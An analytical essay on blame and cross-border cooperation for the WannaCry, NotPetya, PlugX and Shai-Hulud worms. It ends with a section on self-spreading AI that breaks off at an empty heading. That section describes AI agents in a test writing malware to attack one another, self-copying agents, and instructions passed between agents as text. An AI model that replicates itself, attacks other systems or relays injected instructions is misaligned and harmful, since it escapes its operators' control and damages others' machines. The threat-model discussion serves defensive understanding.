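The argument over who was to blame for WannaCry was just beginning on 15 May 2017, three days after the worm appeared. By then the number of infected computers no longer seemed to be rising, a Europol spokesman said in a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral, a South African news site.

### The first accusations

Aleks Gostev, a senior expert at Kaspersky, thought it highly likely that Russian-speaking criminals had released WannaCry. He told Bloomberg that ransomware was traditionally their business and that the attacks had hit the former Soviet Union hardest. The location of the victims was weak evidence, because WannaCry picked its targets on the internet at random, so where it hit hardest depended mostly on where people hadn't installed the patch. Criminals who fear their local police may also avoid local victims, as Conficker A's creator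 did by skipping computers in Ukraine.

Kaspersky and Symantec had separately found similarities between WannaCry and the malware of the Lazarus Group, The Washington Times (2017) reported on 19 May. Lazarus is the security industry's name for the hackers behind the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the United States had blamed on North Korea. A North Korean diplomat at the United Nations called the suspicion "ridiculous" that day, but Kaspersky is a Russian company and had no obvious reason to help the United States build a case against North Korea.

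In Beijing on 15 May 2017, a journalist asked Vladimir Putin about claims that Russia was behind the worm. According to the Kremlin's *Replies to journalists’ questions* (2017), he denied any Russian role and said that Microsoft had "pinned the blame on US security agencies". He added that Washington had rejected a Russian proposal for a cybersecurity agreement the year before, and that the Obama administration later said it was ready to return to the idea but did nothing. He also described the damage in Russia as insubstantial, although the worm had infected the interior ministry.

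Microsoft's position was narrower than Putin made it sound. Its president, Brad Smith, had written the day before that governments should stop stockpiling tools that exploit software flaws, but he did not accuse intelligence agencies of releasing the worm.

Smith's argument also drew attention away from the flaw in Microsoft's own software. A spokesman for the interior ministry of Germany, an American ally, was less sympathetic to Microsoft on this point than the Russian president was. The spokesman compared the company to someone who neglects his homework and then blames others for not reminding him, according to DW's *Putin* (2017).

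An editorial in the state-run China Daily also focused on the leaked American code. It said no clues had yet emerged about who was behind the worm, according to The China Project's *China points finger at America, not North Korea, for cyber attacks* (2017). The editorial accused Washington of hypocrisy over cyber espionage and its restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei, and concluded that China should develop its own core technologies.

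China had reasons to avoid suspecting North Korea, its official ally. North Korea's main internet connection runs through a Chinese company, China Unicom, according to a New York Times article summarised by The China Project. A North Korean attack that locked Chinese police computers would have been embarrassing, especially since North Korea had launched a missile hours before the Beijing forum.

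### Who built the exploit, and who lost it

Gostev and the researchers who spotted the Lazarus similarities were trying to work out who had released the worm, while Putin, Smith and China Daily were mostly talking about who had built the exploit inside it and who had let that exploit leak. North Korea could be guilty of the attack even if the National Security Agency (NSA) had built the exploit and failed to protect it.

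American officials avoided discussing the NSA's part. At a White House briefing in December, Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, said the government told companies about almost 90 percent of the flaws it found. A reporter asked whether this flaw was among the 10 percent it kept. Bossert replied that the flaw probably predated the administration, and that he didn't know what the attackers had got or where they got it.

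When another reporter asked how much the NSA was to blame, he said "not at all", though he accepted that the government needed to protect its tools better. *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), the FBI's case against a North Korean programmer, attributes the exploit's publication to the Shadow Brokers and does not mention the NSA in its chapter on WannaCry.

That chapter does describe another step between the leak and the worm. On 9 May, three days before the outbreak, the security company RiskSense published its own reconstruction of the exploit so that professional testers could check their clients' systems. The British company BAE Systems found that WannaCry's author had probably copied part of this code, which may have saved the author a good deal of work.

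Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, wrote that if a terrorist set off a bomb in New York with explosives supplied by Syria, nobody would discuss the attack without mentioning Syria (quoted in Segal 2017, *Cyber Week in Review*). This is a fair complaint about the American silence, but "supplied" suggests that the NSA handed the tool over deliberately. A closer comparison would be an army whose explosives are stolen from a badly guarded depot and used in a bombing. The army should answer for its poor security, though it didn't plant the bomb. Computer owners who had ignored the March patch also share some of the blame.

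### A Chinese case for cooperation

Li Zheng, a researcher at the Chinese state think tank CICIR, used the same facts to argue for working with the United States. In *WannaCry Calls for Closer China-US Cyber Cooperation*, Li (2017) notes that the worm had no particular target. Li argues that if an attack can hit every internet user, no country can keep itself safe just by improving its own defences, and one country's loss is not another's gain.

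Li then compares digital weapons to makeshift firearms. He argues that an aircraft carrier is hard to steal, but criminals can easily acquire and modify code, so a government that builds such weapons underestimates the danger to everyone, including itself. He concludes that governments should share information about flaws instead of turning them into weapons. He suggests that China and the United States exchange information about hacking groups, conduct joint police work, hold early talks on arms control and increase cooperation between their companies.

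Some of this is persuasive, particularly the point about how easily the tools spread. But Li credits the quick end of the outbreak to patches and to prompt warnings from the Chinese and American response centres. He leaves out the kill switch, which neither government had any part in. He also praises a new Chinese law that requires companies to report flaws, without considering that a government could use those reports to build weapons.

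Li never mentions North Korea, though joint police work on WannaCry would have had to deal with it. Putin had likewise offered an agreement while denying any Russian involvement. Each side was proposing to cooperate on the part of the problem for which the other was responsible. Li and Putin wanted to discuss American cyberweapons, while Washington wanted to discuss the people who had used one.

### The American finding of December 2017

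The United States formally blamed North Korea on 18 December, seven months after the attack, in a newspaper article by Bossert. A US official expressed a "very high level of confidence" that the Lazarus Group had carried out the attack for the North Korean government, according to *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’ for the WannaCry Cyber* (2017), a Reuters story reprinted by Fortune.

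At the briefing the next day, Bossert said investigators had found technical links to known North Korean hacking tools, to the servers and other infrastructure that North Korean hackers used, and to their habits in earlier attacks. He said some of the evidence was classified. He acknowledged that it was hard to find a "smoking gun" and that the conclusion depended on combining many observations.

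Bossert was less convincing about who had given the order. When a reporter pointed out that the code alone could not show that North Korea's leaders had ordered the attack, Bossert described detective work on the hackers' past behaviour. He had said earlier that everything in North Korea happens at its leaders' direction, which is a reasonable assumption about a dictatorship but not evidence about WannaCry.

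He named five governments that had seen the American analysis and joined in denouncing North Korea: Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered it "highly likely" that Lazarus was responsible, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns North Korean actor for WannaCry attacks*. The Australian Government's *Attributing the ‘WannaCry’ ramsomware to North Korea* (2017) has no such qualifier and cites both Australia's intelligence agencies and consultations with allies. Maruyama (2017) explains in *The U.S. Statement on North Korea’s Cyberattacks* that Japan supported the American announcement as a way of maximising pressure on North Korea.

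The agreement of six governments was stronger evidence than one government's opinion, but weaker than six independent investigations would have been, because all five allies had seen the American analysis. Four of them also routinely share intelligence with the United States as members of the Five Eyes alliance.

The allies also disagreed about the motive. Bossert thought the attack was "meant to cause havoc", with the ransom as a side benefit. The British minister said the attack showed North Korea using its hackers to get around sanctions, which suggests the motive was money. If so, North Korea had little success, as about 330 victims had paid a total of just over $140,000 by early August, according to Shields.

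### How Russia, China and North Korea responded

Bossert said that people in Russia and China "took this one badly", but neither government joined the accusation. He gave them little reason to join. In the same briefing, he listed Russia and, "at times", China among the bad actors that the United States was trying to force off the internet, and boasted of removing Kaspersky's software from federal networks. The day before, a new American security strategy had called both countries "revisionist powers".

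Neither Russia nor China seems to have commented officially on the finding that December. China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, could have done so at her press briefing on 19 December. China-US Focus' *China urges U.S. to abandon Cold War mentality* (2017) reports her criticism of the US security strategy but does not mention WannaCry. She may have answered a question about the worm without the press reporting it.

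China had been more forthcoming three years earlier, after the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony attack. Within three days Hua told reporters that China opposed all forms of cyberattack, and that its foreign minister had discussed the subject with the American secretary of state by phone, according to the Shanghai news site SHINE. So China already had a way to respond to an American accusation without accepting or rejecting it. If it chose not to do so over WannaCry, we can't tell from its silence whether it doubted the evidence, wanted to spare North Korea or had some other reason.

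On 21 December North Korea's foreign ministry denied the accusation, calling it "absurd" and a "grave political provocation", and vowed to retaliate, according to DW's *North Korea denies US cyberattack accusation* (2017). The ministry also said that Washington wanted an excuse for more sanctions, NK News reported. A few days later Pak Song-Il, a North Korean envoy to the United Nations, said of the Americans, "If they are so sure, show us the evidence", according to The Washington Times (2017).

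Some American experts had a similar complaint, though they did not necessarily doubt the conclusion. Officials had asked the public to trust the finding while withholding much of the evidence for it. Kristen Eichensehr, quoted by Segal, wrote that Bossert's article did little to set a standard of evidence for governments that accuse others of cyberattacks.

### The complaint against Park Jin Hyok

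The United States published much more evidence nine months later, on 6 September 2018, when it unsealed a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. Nathan Shields, an FBI agent, had set out the case in a sworn statement of more than 170 pages. Investigators had used about 100 search warrants to examine roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and had sent other countries about 85 formal requests for evidence.

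According to Shields, the worm released in May 2017 was the third version of WannaCry. He calls the earlier ones version 0, from February, and version 1, from March and April. They encrypted files in much the same way but could not spread across the internet by themselves, so few people noticed them. Shields argues first that the same people wrote all three versions, and then that the people who wrote the early ones had also attacked Sony and several banks.

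The first step relies on source code, the readable instructions that programmers write. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions. Victims receive only those, and rebuilding the source code from them is slow and difficult. The versions had large parts in common but differed in ways that would have been hard to achieve without the source code. The FBI and security companies searched collections of malware and found no public copy of that source code from before the outbreak.

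The strongest evidence for the second step is a table of numbers. When a computer opens a connection using TLS, which encrypts ordinary web traffic, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. Lazarus Group malware sent a fake list, built from a table in its code, to make its traffic look like normal browsing. Version 0 of WannaCry contained an identical table. Investigators had also found that table in malware recovered from Sony, a bank in the Philippines and another bank in Southeast Asia.

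Shields adds a range of other evidence, some of it much weaker:

| Evidence | What it suggests | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All three versions share code, and nobody found the early source code in public | The same team wrote all three | Someone could have stolen or bought the code privately |
| Version 0 has the same data table as malware from Sony and the banks | That team was the Lazarus Group | The same |
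| A server in Saudi Arabia controlled a program that spread version 1; the Lazarus hackers had earlier used it to create an account for emailing Bangladeshi banks | Lazarus also ran the version 1 attacks | Other hackers could have broken into the same server |
| Someone at a North Korean internet address read a RiskSense researcher's blog about the exploit on five days between 23 April and 12 May | Lazarus was following work on the exploit before the attack | Many security researchers were doing the same |
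| Ransoms from versions 1 and 2 went through some of the same currency exchanges, apparently with the same unusual version of the Tor anonymous browser | The same people collected both sets of payments | Other people used that browser version too |
| The computer that produced the ransom messages had Korean fonts, and its clock may have been nine hours ahead of UTC | The author worked in Korean | Both are easy to fake, and North Korea had left that time zone in 2015 |

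Shields acknowledges that some of these details, including the browser and the similar passwords in the three versions, are not conclusive by themselves. His case depends on how well they fit together. For example, the hackers who sent fake recruitment emails to employees of the American arms company Lockheed Martin had also used the North Korean address in the table, so whoever read about the exploit from that address was unlikely to be doing so out of curiosity alone.

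The evidence against Park himself is less direct. He worked for Chosun Expo, which Shields describes as a front company for the North Korean government, and spent some time between 2011 and 2013 with a team of its programmers in Dalian, China. Email accounts he used there had many links to accounts from which the hackers later attacked Sony and Bangladesh's central bank. This supports the charge that he belonged to the group, but the chapter on WannaCry hardly mentions him, apart from noting that his résumé listed a common programming tool that was also used for the worm.

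Park faced two conspiracy charges, with maximum sentences of five and 20 years. The US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* notes that the law presumes him innocent. A complaint need only show probable cause, a much lower standard than a conviction requires. American officials believed he was in North Korea, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018), so a court was unlikely to test the evidence.

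### How strong the case is

The most serious doubt is whether someone framed North Korea. A forger can install Korean fonts, change a clock and copy fragments of another group's code. The shared source code is harder to explain as a forgery, but a forger could have obtained it. The NSA lost control of its exploit, and Lazarus may have lost control of some of its tools too.

But a forger would have needed much more than stolen code. He would have had to start in February with an obscure program, plant it on a network that already contained other Lazarus malware, and use servers that Lazarus had broken into. He would have done this months before anyone had reason to look, and before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit that made the worm famous. A much simpler explanation is that Lazarus was testing ransomware that spring and added the exploit when it became available.

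Another possibility is that Lazarus wrote WannaCry but someone else released the final version. The ransom payments count against this, because whoever collected them moved the money in much the same way as the people behind version 1. An outsider who had taken over the program would presumably have kept the money for himself, so the similarity would have to be a coincidence.

It is also unclear why North Korea would do something so clumsy. WannaCry hit China, North Korea's main ally, and had no automatic way of telling which victims had paid. A reporter at the December briefing said such indiscriminate chaos was not the country's usual style. Haste might explain the clumsiness. The worm's author had at most three days to use RiskSense's code, and the file containing the ransom note recorded only four minutes of editing, compared with 156 for version 1. A hurried team might have released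 the worm before it was ready, or even by accident. The public evidence cannot show whether WannaCry was a deliberate attack or a botched test.

People working for the North Korean government very likely wrote WannaCry and likely released it. There is little public evidence about whether the country's leaders ordered the attack or what they wanted from it. Bossert was confident that they ordered it and may have had classified evidence, but the complaint doesn't include evidence that would justify his confidence.

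### Sanctions in 2018 and 2020

The US Treasury sanctioned Park and Chosun Expo on the day the complaint became public. The European Union followed in July 2020 with its first sanctions for cyberattacks. Its list of six people and three organisations included Chosun Expo, for supporting WannaCry and other attacks, but not Park. The EU froze any assets the company had in Europe and banned Europeans from sending it money.

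The European sanctions brought more governments into the response, including those of France, Germany and Spain, where the worm had hit Renault, the railways and the phone company Telefónica respectively. They revealed little new about who wrote the worm, whereas the complaint had added evidence and named a suspect. The sanctions probably did North Korea little harm, since a front company for its hackers had little reason to keep money in a European bank.

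The EU's list also included Chinese and Russian targets, listed for other attacks. China and Russia could hardly have endorsed the measure against North Korea without lending support to those against their own citizens.

### Whether the argument slowed the response

The dispute over blame came too late to hinder containment much, because Marcus Hutchins had registered the kill-switch domain three days before Putin spoke and seven months before the American finding. Li cited the reaction of Chinese and American companies as proof that the two countries could work together.

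Cleanup was slow, but the kill switch had done more than the dispute to make it less urgent. The dispute could have done more to hinder efforts to punish North Korea, though the Americans had few options left anyway. Bossert said that President Trump had already used almost every means of pressure "short of starving the people of North Korea to death", and Segal agreed that few options remained. Companies could still act, and Microsoft and Facebook had disrupted North Korean hackers' operations the week before the announcement, partly by closing the hackers' accounts.

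China was much better placed than the United States to hinder the hackers. China Unicom provided North Korea's main internet connection and may have had records that could confirm or undermine the American case. Chosun Expo had an office in China, and Chinese police could have expelled its programmers. Bossert asked other affected countries in the region to help stop North Koreans from hacking abroad, but he didn't name China.

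The United States publicly accused North Korea in December, but this probably does little to explain the lack of Chinese help. China Daily was already steering attention away from North Korea in May, before any government had formally accused the country.

The dispute over blame might have done much more harm if WannaCry's kill switch had been a .cn name that only the Chinese registry could activate. The defenders would then have needed Beijing's help quickly, in the same week that its state press was blaming the NSA. China might still have agreed, since its own universities and police were among the victims. When the defenders asked for China's help against Conficker, though, no government had accused another.

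## Botnets and worms after 2017, and the channels that closed

On 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, a worm that researchers called NotPetya used the same leaked American exploit, EternalBlue. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to their accounting software and spread through their internal networks, using EternalBlue on unpatched machines and stolen passwords on others. It demanded a ransom, but paying was useless because the attackers had no way to restore the files. NotPetya had no kill-switch domain and needed no control server, so no registry could help, and each company had to disconnect its own machines.

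### NotPetya and the Russian military

The security company ESET said 80 percent of NotPetya's damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The malware also hit multinational companies badly. The shipping company Maersk spent up to $300 million replacing computers and servers.

Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, and the White House did the same within hours, calling the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". Russia denied it and pointed out that the worm had infected Russian computers too, Fortune (2018) reported. This is a weak defence, because a state can aim a worm at one country and fail to keep it there, and most of the damage was in Ukraine, which Russia was fighting.

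In October 2020 an American grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and accused four of them of writing parts of NotPetya. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) puts the losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion. One, a Pennsylvania hospital group, lost critical systems for about a week. The department thanked Ukraine, Georgia, South Korea, New Zealand and Britain for their help, which Russia could hardly have given without investigating its own military.

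### A $7 takeover

PlugX, a program for controlling other people's Windows computers, dates from 2008. In 2020 a hacking group called Mustang Panda released a version that copies itself onto USB drives, probably to reach computers with no internet connection. The FBI believes the Chinese government pays this group.

The infected drive displays a shortcut with the drive's own name and hides the real files in a folder. When someone clicks the shortcut, PlugX opens a window with the files, so nothing seems wrong, and copies itself to the computer. It then checks every 30 seconds for new drives to infect, according to SecurityWeek's *Self Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*. Researchers call it a worm, but it is a borderline case because someone has to click the shortcut for it to infect a computer.

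Every copy of this version reported to one IP address written into its code. By September 2023, nothing was running there. The French security company Sekoia thinks the operators gave up because the worm had infected far more machines than they could manage.

*Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes how Sekoia paid $7 to take over the address that PlugX contacted for orders. Sekoia's server was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second. Unlike Conficker, PlugX contacted only one address, and no registry or government had to approve the purchase.

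Unlike Conficker's opponents, Sekoia could also send commands to the infected machines. PlugX encrypts its messages with RC4, which uses the same key on both sides. The first part of the key was in the malware, which Sekoia had already analysed, and the server supplied the second part. PlugX did not check for its author's signature, so it would accept commands from anyone who controlled the server's address.

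This left two ways to clean the machines:

- **Self-deletion.** PlugX has a built-in command that makes it delete its files, its startup entries and finally itself. One reply from the server is enough, and the same reply works on every machine. But any infected USB drive stays infected.
- **A removal program.** Six replies make the machine save and run a small program written by Sekoia. This also cleans a USB drive if one is plugged in, and moves the owner's files back to where they were. It is much more intrusive, because it rearranges files on somebody else's drive.

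Neither method reaches an unplugged drive or a computer that never goes online, which is why Aimé and Meslay considered the worm "nearly unstoppable". But leaving the worm alone was also risky, because anyone who later acquired the address or could intercept traffic to it could have used the infected machines for new attacks.

### Why Sekoia asked each country first

Sekoia could have sent the deletion command to every machine that contacted its server, but it worried about the legal consequences. Changing a computer's contents without permission is a crime in many countries, even if the change is helpful. Sekoia therefore left the decision to each country's police, response team or cybersecurity authority, an approach it called "sovereign disinfection".

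Matching infected machines to countries took care, because a computer in one country may connect through another, for example by satellite. According to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*, Sekoia asked each national authority for a list of the networks it was willing to have cleaned. For the next three months, any infected machine that made contact from a listed network would receive the removal command.

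Police had been less careful in August 2023, when the FBI redirected the traffic of Qakbot, a criminal botnet, through its own servers and instructed infected computers in the United States and elsewhere to download an uninstaller. PlugX was more delicate because it was a spying tool that had infected governments, and whoever ran its server could list and copy files on their machines. A government that found French police sending commands to its computers might have doubted that the police had only deleted the malware.

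French police had control of the server by July 2024, and the Paris prosecutor supervised the operation. The FBI joined in August. Its procedure appears in the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*:

1. An infected machine contacts the server in France.
2. The server asks it for its internet address.
3. If the address is American, the server sends the self-delete command.
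4. The FBI later notifies the machine's internet provider, which is asked to tell the customer.

An American judge had to approve this. A federal rule allows one judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more court districts, and each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI needed nine of them. It had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files. Although the countries gave their consent, the owners did not give theirs and learned of the search only afterwards, because the FBI feared that publicity would prompt the hackers to change the malware.

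The FBI used internet addresses to keep the cleanup within the United States. According to the affidavit, these addresses show a computer's location only "within limits", so the FBI may have cleaned a few foreign machines that connected through American networks.

### How much the cleanup achieved

The numbers that the participants published differ greatly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
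|---|---|
| More than 2.5 million | Addresses that contacted Sekoia's server in six months, from over 170 countries |
| 90,000 to 100,000 | Addresses that contacted it on a typical day |
| At least 45,000 | American addresses that contacted it between September 2023 and December 2024 |
| 5,539 | Addresses that received removal commands in the international campaign |
| About 4,258 | American computers and networks cleaned |

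The daily figure is the best guide to the botnet's size. Sekoia also estimated that the worm was causing 20,000 new infections a day, but most of these were probably old infections with new IP addresses. Growth at that rate would have doubled the daily figure in under a week, and it barely changed.

By this measure the campaign reached only a small part of the botnet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 expressed interest in removing the worm and ten did so. The technical work was not the obstacle, because Sekoia had built a website where officials could select networks and start the cleaning. Some governments may have lacked the legal power, or decided that a few hundred infected computers did not justify the administrative work.

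The campaign sent 59,475 commands to those 5,539 addresses, an average of nearly eleven each. Some addresses must have had many computers behind them, and some machines may have been reinfected by a USB drive that the simpler method had not cleaned.

The Paris prosecutor reported in July 2024 that the first cleaned machines were mostly in France, with others in Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria. The United States followed. Most of these countries are small and allied with the United States, while the worst infections were in Nigeria, India, Iran and Indonesia. Asking governments for consent avoided a diplomatic dispute but left the worm in place wherever a government did not reply.

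Senki's *PlugX Infections*, an undated notice to network operators, gives a much lower figure of about 9,000 infected devices. If the notice came after the campaign and counted infections in a similar way, the worm had declined a great deal, but a different counting method could explain much of the gap.

Mustang Panda lost little because it had already abandoned the server. Google has since found a campaign that hijacked its targets' web traffic to install PlugX.

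### What China said

The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* announced the operation on 14 January 2025 and accused the Chinese government of paying for this version of PlugX. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, denied the accusation. He told Courthouse News that cyberattacks are hard to trace and that the United States should stop its "unfounded smear attacks on China" (*DOJ discloses operation that wiped China-backed malware from thousands of US computers*, 2025).

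In the remarks that Courthouse News printed, Liu objected to the accusation but not to the removal. The foreign ministry's published transcripts for the next two days, including China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 15, 2025* (2025), do not mention PlugX. If China had complained that foreigners deleted the worm, it would have seemed to be speaking for the worm's owner.

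China may also have been a victim. Candid.Technology's *PlugX malware affects millions of IP address*, which reproduces Sekoia's map, ranks China third for infections, after Nigeria and India, though The Record's list of the leading countries omits it. The worm spreads on USB drives, so a Chinese engineer could easily have brought it home. China is not publicly known to have asked Sekoia to clean Chinese machines. To do so, it would have had to tell a French company, working with French police, which Chinese networks to enter.

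Zhou (2025) reported in *China tells US to stop cyberattacks on tech firms* that on 17 January CNCERT, China's national response team, accused American intelligence agencies of hacking a Chinese research institute and a large technology company. The timing may be a coincidence, since such investigations usually take longer than three days. CNCERT's new role matters more than the date, because an American company that wanted its help with a botnet, as Microsoft did with Nitol in 2012, would now be asking an organisation that publicly accuses American intelligence agencies of hacking.

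The Chinese and American governments still talked. In April 2025 a journalist asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about an American report that, at a meeting the previous December, Chinese officials had hinted that China was responsible for attacks on American infrastructure. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025) calls this account "complete disinformation", but its full title refers to a "China-US Cybersecurity Dialogue". Such diplomatic meetings are little use for urgent technical work, such as getting a domain name blocked the same day.

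### Criminal botnets and suspects in Russia

European police have meanwhile made takedowns of criminal botnets almost routine. In Operation Endgame, which Europol coordinates, they target the programs that criminals use to break into computers and install ransomware. The first phase, in May 2024, took more than 100 servers offline and led to four arrests, three in Ukraine and one in Armenia. A second phase in May 2025 took down about 300 servers, and a third that November took down more than 1,000. The core members are France, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Britain and the United States. Canada and Australia have joined some phases, but Russia and China have not taken part.

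Many of the suspects are in Russia, where these police cannot arrest them, so the police publish names and photographs and seize whatever money they can. In May 2025 the United States charged Rustam Gallyamov of Moscow with leading Qakbot and moved to keep more than $24 million in cryptocurrency it had seized from him. Neither Gallyamov nor the operators of the Sality botnet, who were apparently also in Russia, could be arrested.

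Russia has occasionally acted against cybercriminals itself. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, found that Russian and American police still cooperated on some cybercrime in 2022. In January of that year, the FSB arrested alleged members of the ransomware gang REvil, saying it had acted at Washington's request. Russia tried them at home and sent none to the United States. It invaded Ukraine six weeks after the arrests, and it's hard to find a comparable case of cooperation since.

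### The contacts that closed

In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST, a global association through which incident response teams find and vet one another, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. According to CovertAction Magazine, a partisan publication hostile to American foreign policy, the suspended Russian teams included RU-CERT, which handles incidents across the Russian internet, and those of the central bank and several security companies. FIRST is an American non-profit, so sanctions may have left it little choice.

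TF-CSIRT, the European equivalent, also lists RU-CERT's accreditation as suspended, apparently from 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion. Its directory still gives the team's postal address and office hours, so a foreign engineer can contact RU-CERT, but without TF-CSIRT's assurance that the team follows the agreed rules for handling confidential data.

One of the suspended teams belonged to Kaspersky, which had helped block Conficker's domain names in 2009. In *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022), Kaspersky ICS CERT argues that the decision undermined "the fundamental principle of trust" among experts from different countries.

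By then the US government had already removed Kaspersky's software from federal networks. In 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the company from supplying antivirus updates to anyone in the United States after 29 September. The company also had to stop running its Kaspersky Security Network, which collects reports of suspicious files, on Americans' computers.

The department's reasoning in the Federal Register starts from Russia's jurisdiction over Kaspersky. Antivirus software can read almost any file on a computer and regularly receives instructions from its maker, so a government that can coerce the maker can use the software to get into customers' computers. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, notes that critics have repeatedly accused Kaspersky of helping Russian operations. The ban would make sense even if every past accusation were false, but Kaspersky now sees less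 of what is infecting American machines, and American users lose the protection of a company that often finds new malware early.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the ban, says it does not cover threat intelligence, training or advice that is "purely informational or educational". A list of domain names that a worm will use next month would seem to qualify. If Conficker appeared today, Kaspersky could probably still give an American company such a list, but it could not protect the company's computers itself.

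Despite their isolation, the Russian security companies Kaspersky, Positive Technologies and Security Code all made record profits in 2024, Lawfare reported. Positive Technologies advises foreign customers to add a Russian supplier so they don't depend on one side. It is also one of the organisations that can report malicious .ru domain names to Russian registrars, but a Western company that wanted one blocked might now hesitate to contact it.

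Microsoft closed a different kind of channel in 2025. It runs a programme that gives selected security companies advance details of flaws in its products, so that they can write protection before attackers study the patch. In July 2025 hackers, some of whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state, broke into organisations through a flaw in its SharePoint software. People suspected a leak from the programme, though Microsoft has not publicly shown one.

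Microsoft then stopped sending working attack code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. Those companies now receive a general description when the patch comes out. The precaution is sensible because Chinese rules give companies only 48 hours to report a flaw to the industry ministry. But Chinese antivirus companies now start work later, so a worm that uses the flaw may infect more machines in China, and it would spread from them to American machines as readily as to Chinese ones.

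### The contacts that remain

The route through ICANN, which worked with China in 2009 and Russia in 2014, is still open. Ukraine asked ICANN in February 2022 to revoke the .ru domain, and ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral. Agreeing would have left it with nobody in Moscow to ask for help. Russian registrars still block malicious domain names quickly when Russian organisations report them, but no public case since 2022 shows whether they would act as quickly on a request from Washington or Kyiv.

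China has kept more of its contacts than Russia has. FIRST did not suspend CNCERT, and neither did the Asia-Pacific association of response teams, whose members also include teams from Japan and Taiwan. The Shadowserver Foundation still offers free infection data to national response teams whichever side their governments are on. These arrangements all pass on warnings but do not commit anyone to act on them.

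### Worms in shared software

The largest new worm of 2025, Shai-Hulud, spread through software that programmers share. Most modern programs include hundreds of small packages written by strangers, and JavaScript programmers download theirs from a public library called npm. Shai-Hulud began infecting these packages in September. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys and published what it found on GitHub, a site for storing code. If it found a key for npm, it also added itself to the victim's own packages, which spread it to the people who installed them.

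GitHub, which Microsoft owns, contained the outbreak. Because GitHub runs npm, it could by itself delete more than 500 infected packages and block uploads that contained the worm's code. Security companies found the infected packages, and the American government published a warning. Nobody needed permission from a foreign registry or court.

A second version appeared in November, infected hundreds more packages and exposed stolen data in more than 25,000 GitHub repositories. As with Conficker, containment was quick but cleanup depended on people with other priorities. Deleting the packages had stopped the first version from spreading, but it could not make thousands of programmers replace their stolen keys or change how they worked.

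China was involved to some extent, because many Chinese programmers download npm packages from a copy of the library inside the country. Such a copy can keep offering an infected package until its operator also removes it. The operator has a strong reason to do so, because its own users are at risk.

### Can rivals still work together?

A pessimist could point out that no Chinese or Russian organisation is publicly credited in any of these operations, although registries in both countries once blocked domain names for Western defenders. Several channels between the engineers have also closed since then.

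An optimist would reply that companies still contained PlugX, Sality and Shai-Hulud, and that governments were therefore never the important part of the defence and companies can manage without them.

The optimist is right about the results, but these cases were fairly easy. PlugX relied on an address that anyone could buy, Sality's network accepted false entries from outsiders, and Shai-Hulud spread through a package registry owned by an American company, so nobody had to ask Beijing or Moscow for help. The cases show that the West can often contain a worm without its rivals, but they offer very little evidence about whether those rivals would help if it couldn't.

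The evidence for pessimism has a similar gap. The closed channels mostly carried confidential information, such as unpublished flaws and data on infected machines, which rivals had been reluctant to share even in 2009. Blocking a domain name at home never required membership of FIRST, and a Chinese or Russian registry could still do it based on a public analysis, for the same selfish reasons as before.

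The difference would matter in a case like Conficker B, where the defence fails unless a rival state's domain registry joins within days. ICANN could still put the defenders in touch with the registry, as it did in 2009, but this time a public accusation might well come first.

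## What a self-spreading AI could do, and which old defences would still work

Conficker, WannaCry and Shai-Hulud could only do what their programmers had written into them. A self-spreading AI, which copies itself and keeps running without human direction, could work out how to get into the next machine.

A self-spreading AI would have to copy more than an ordinary worm does. The largest part is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. The copy also needs software to run the model and a harness, the program that lets the model issue commands and read the results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term self-replication only when an AI agent sets up a complete working copy of all these parts on other machines without human supervision.

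The companies that make Claude and GPT keep the weights on their own servers. A self-spreading AI would therefore most likely use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

### Other things people call AI worms

An AI can write an ordinary worm. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which several AI agents worked on the same virtual machine without knowing about one another. Within four hours they had written self-replicating malware to attack each other. Once such a worm is spreading, defenders can reverse-engineer it as they did Conficker.

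A worm can also query a commercial AI model and act on the answers. *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents that copy themselves but depend on a leading commercial model for their reasoning. The company that runs the model can stop them by closing their accounts, at least until open-weight models are good enough for the agents to use instead.

A third kind spreads as text. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies malicious instructions that one AI agent reads from a file and passes on to others. This kind requires no flaw in the network software, but it only works where people already run AI agents.

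### What tests have found

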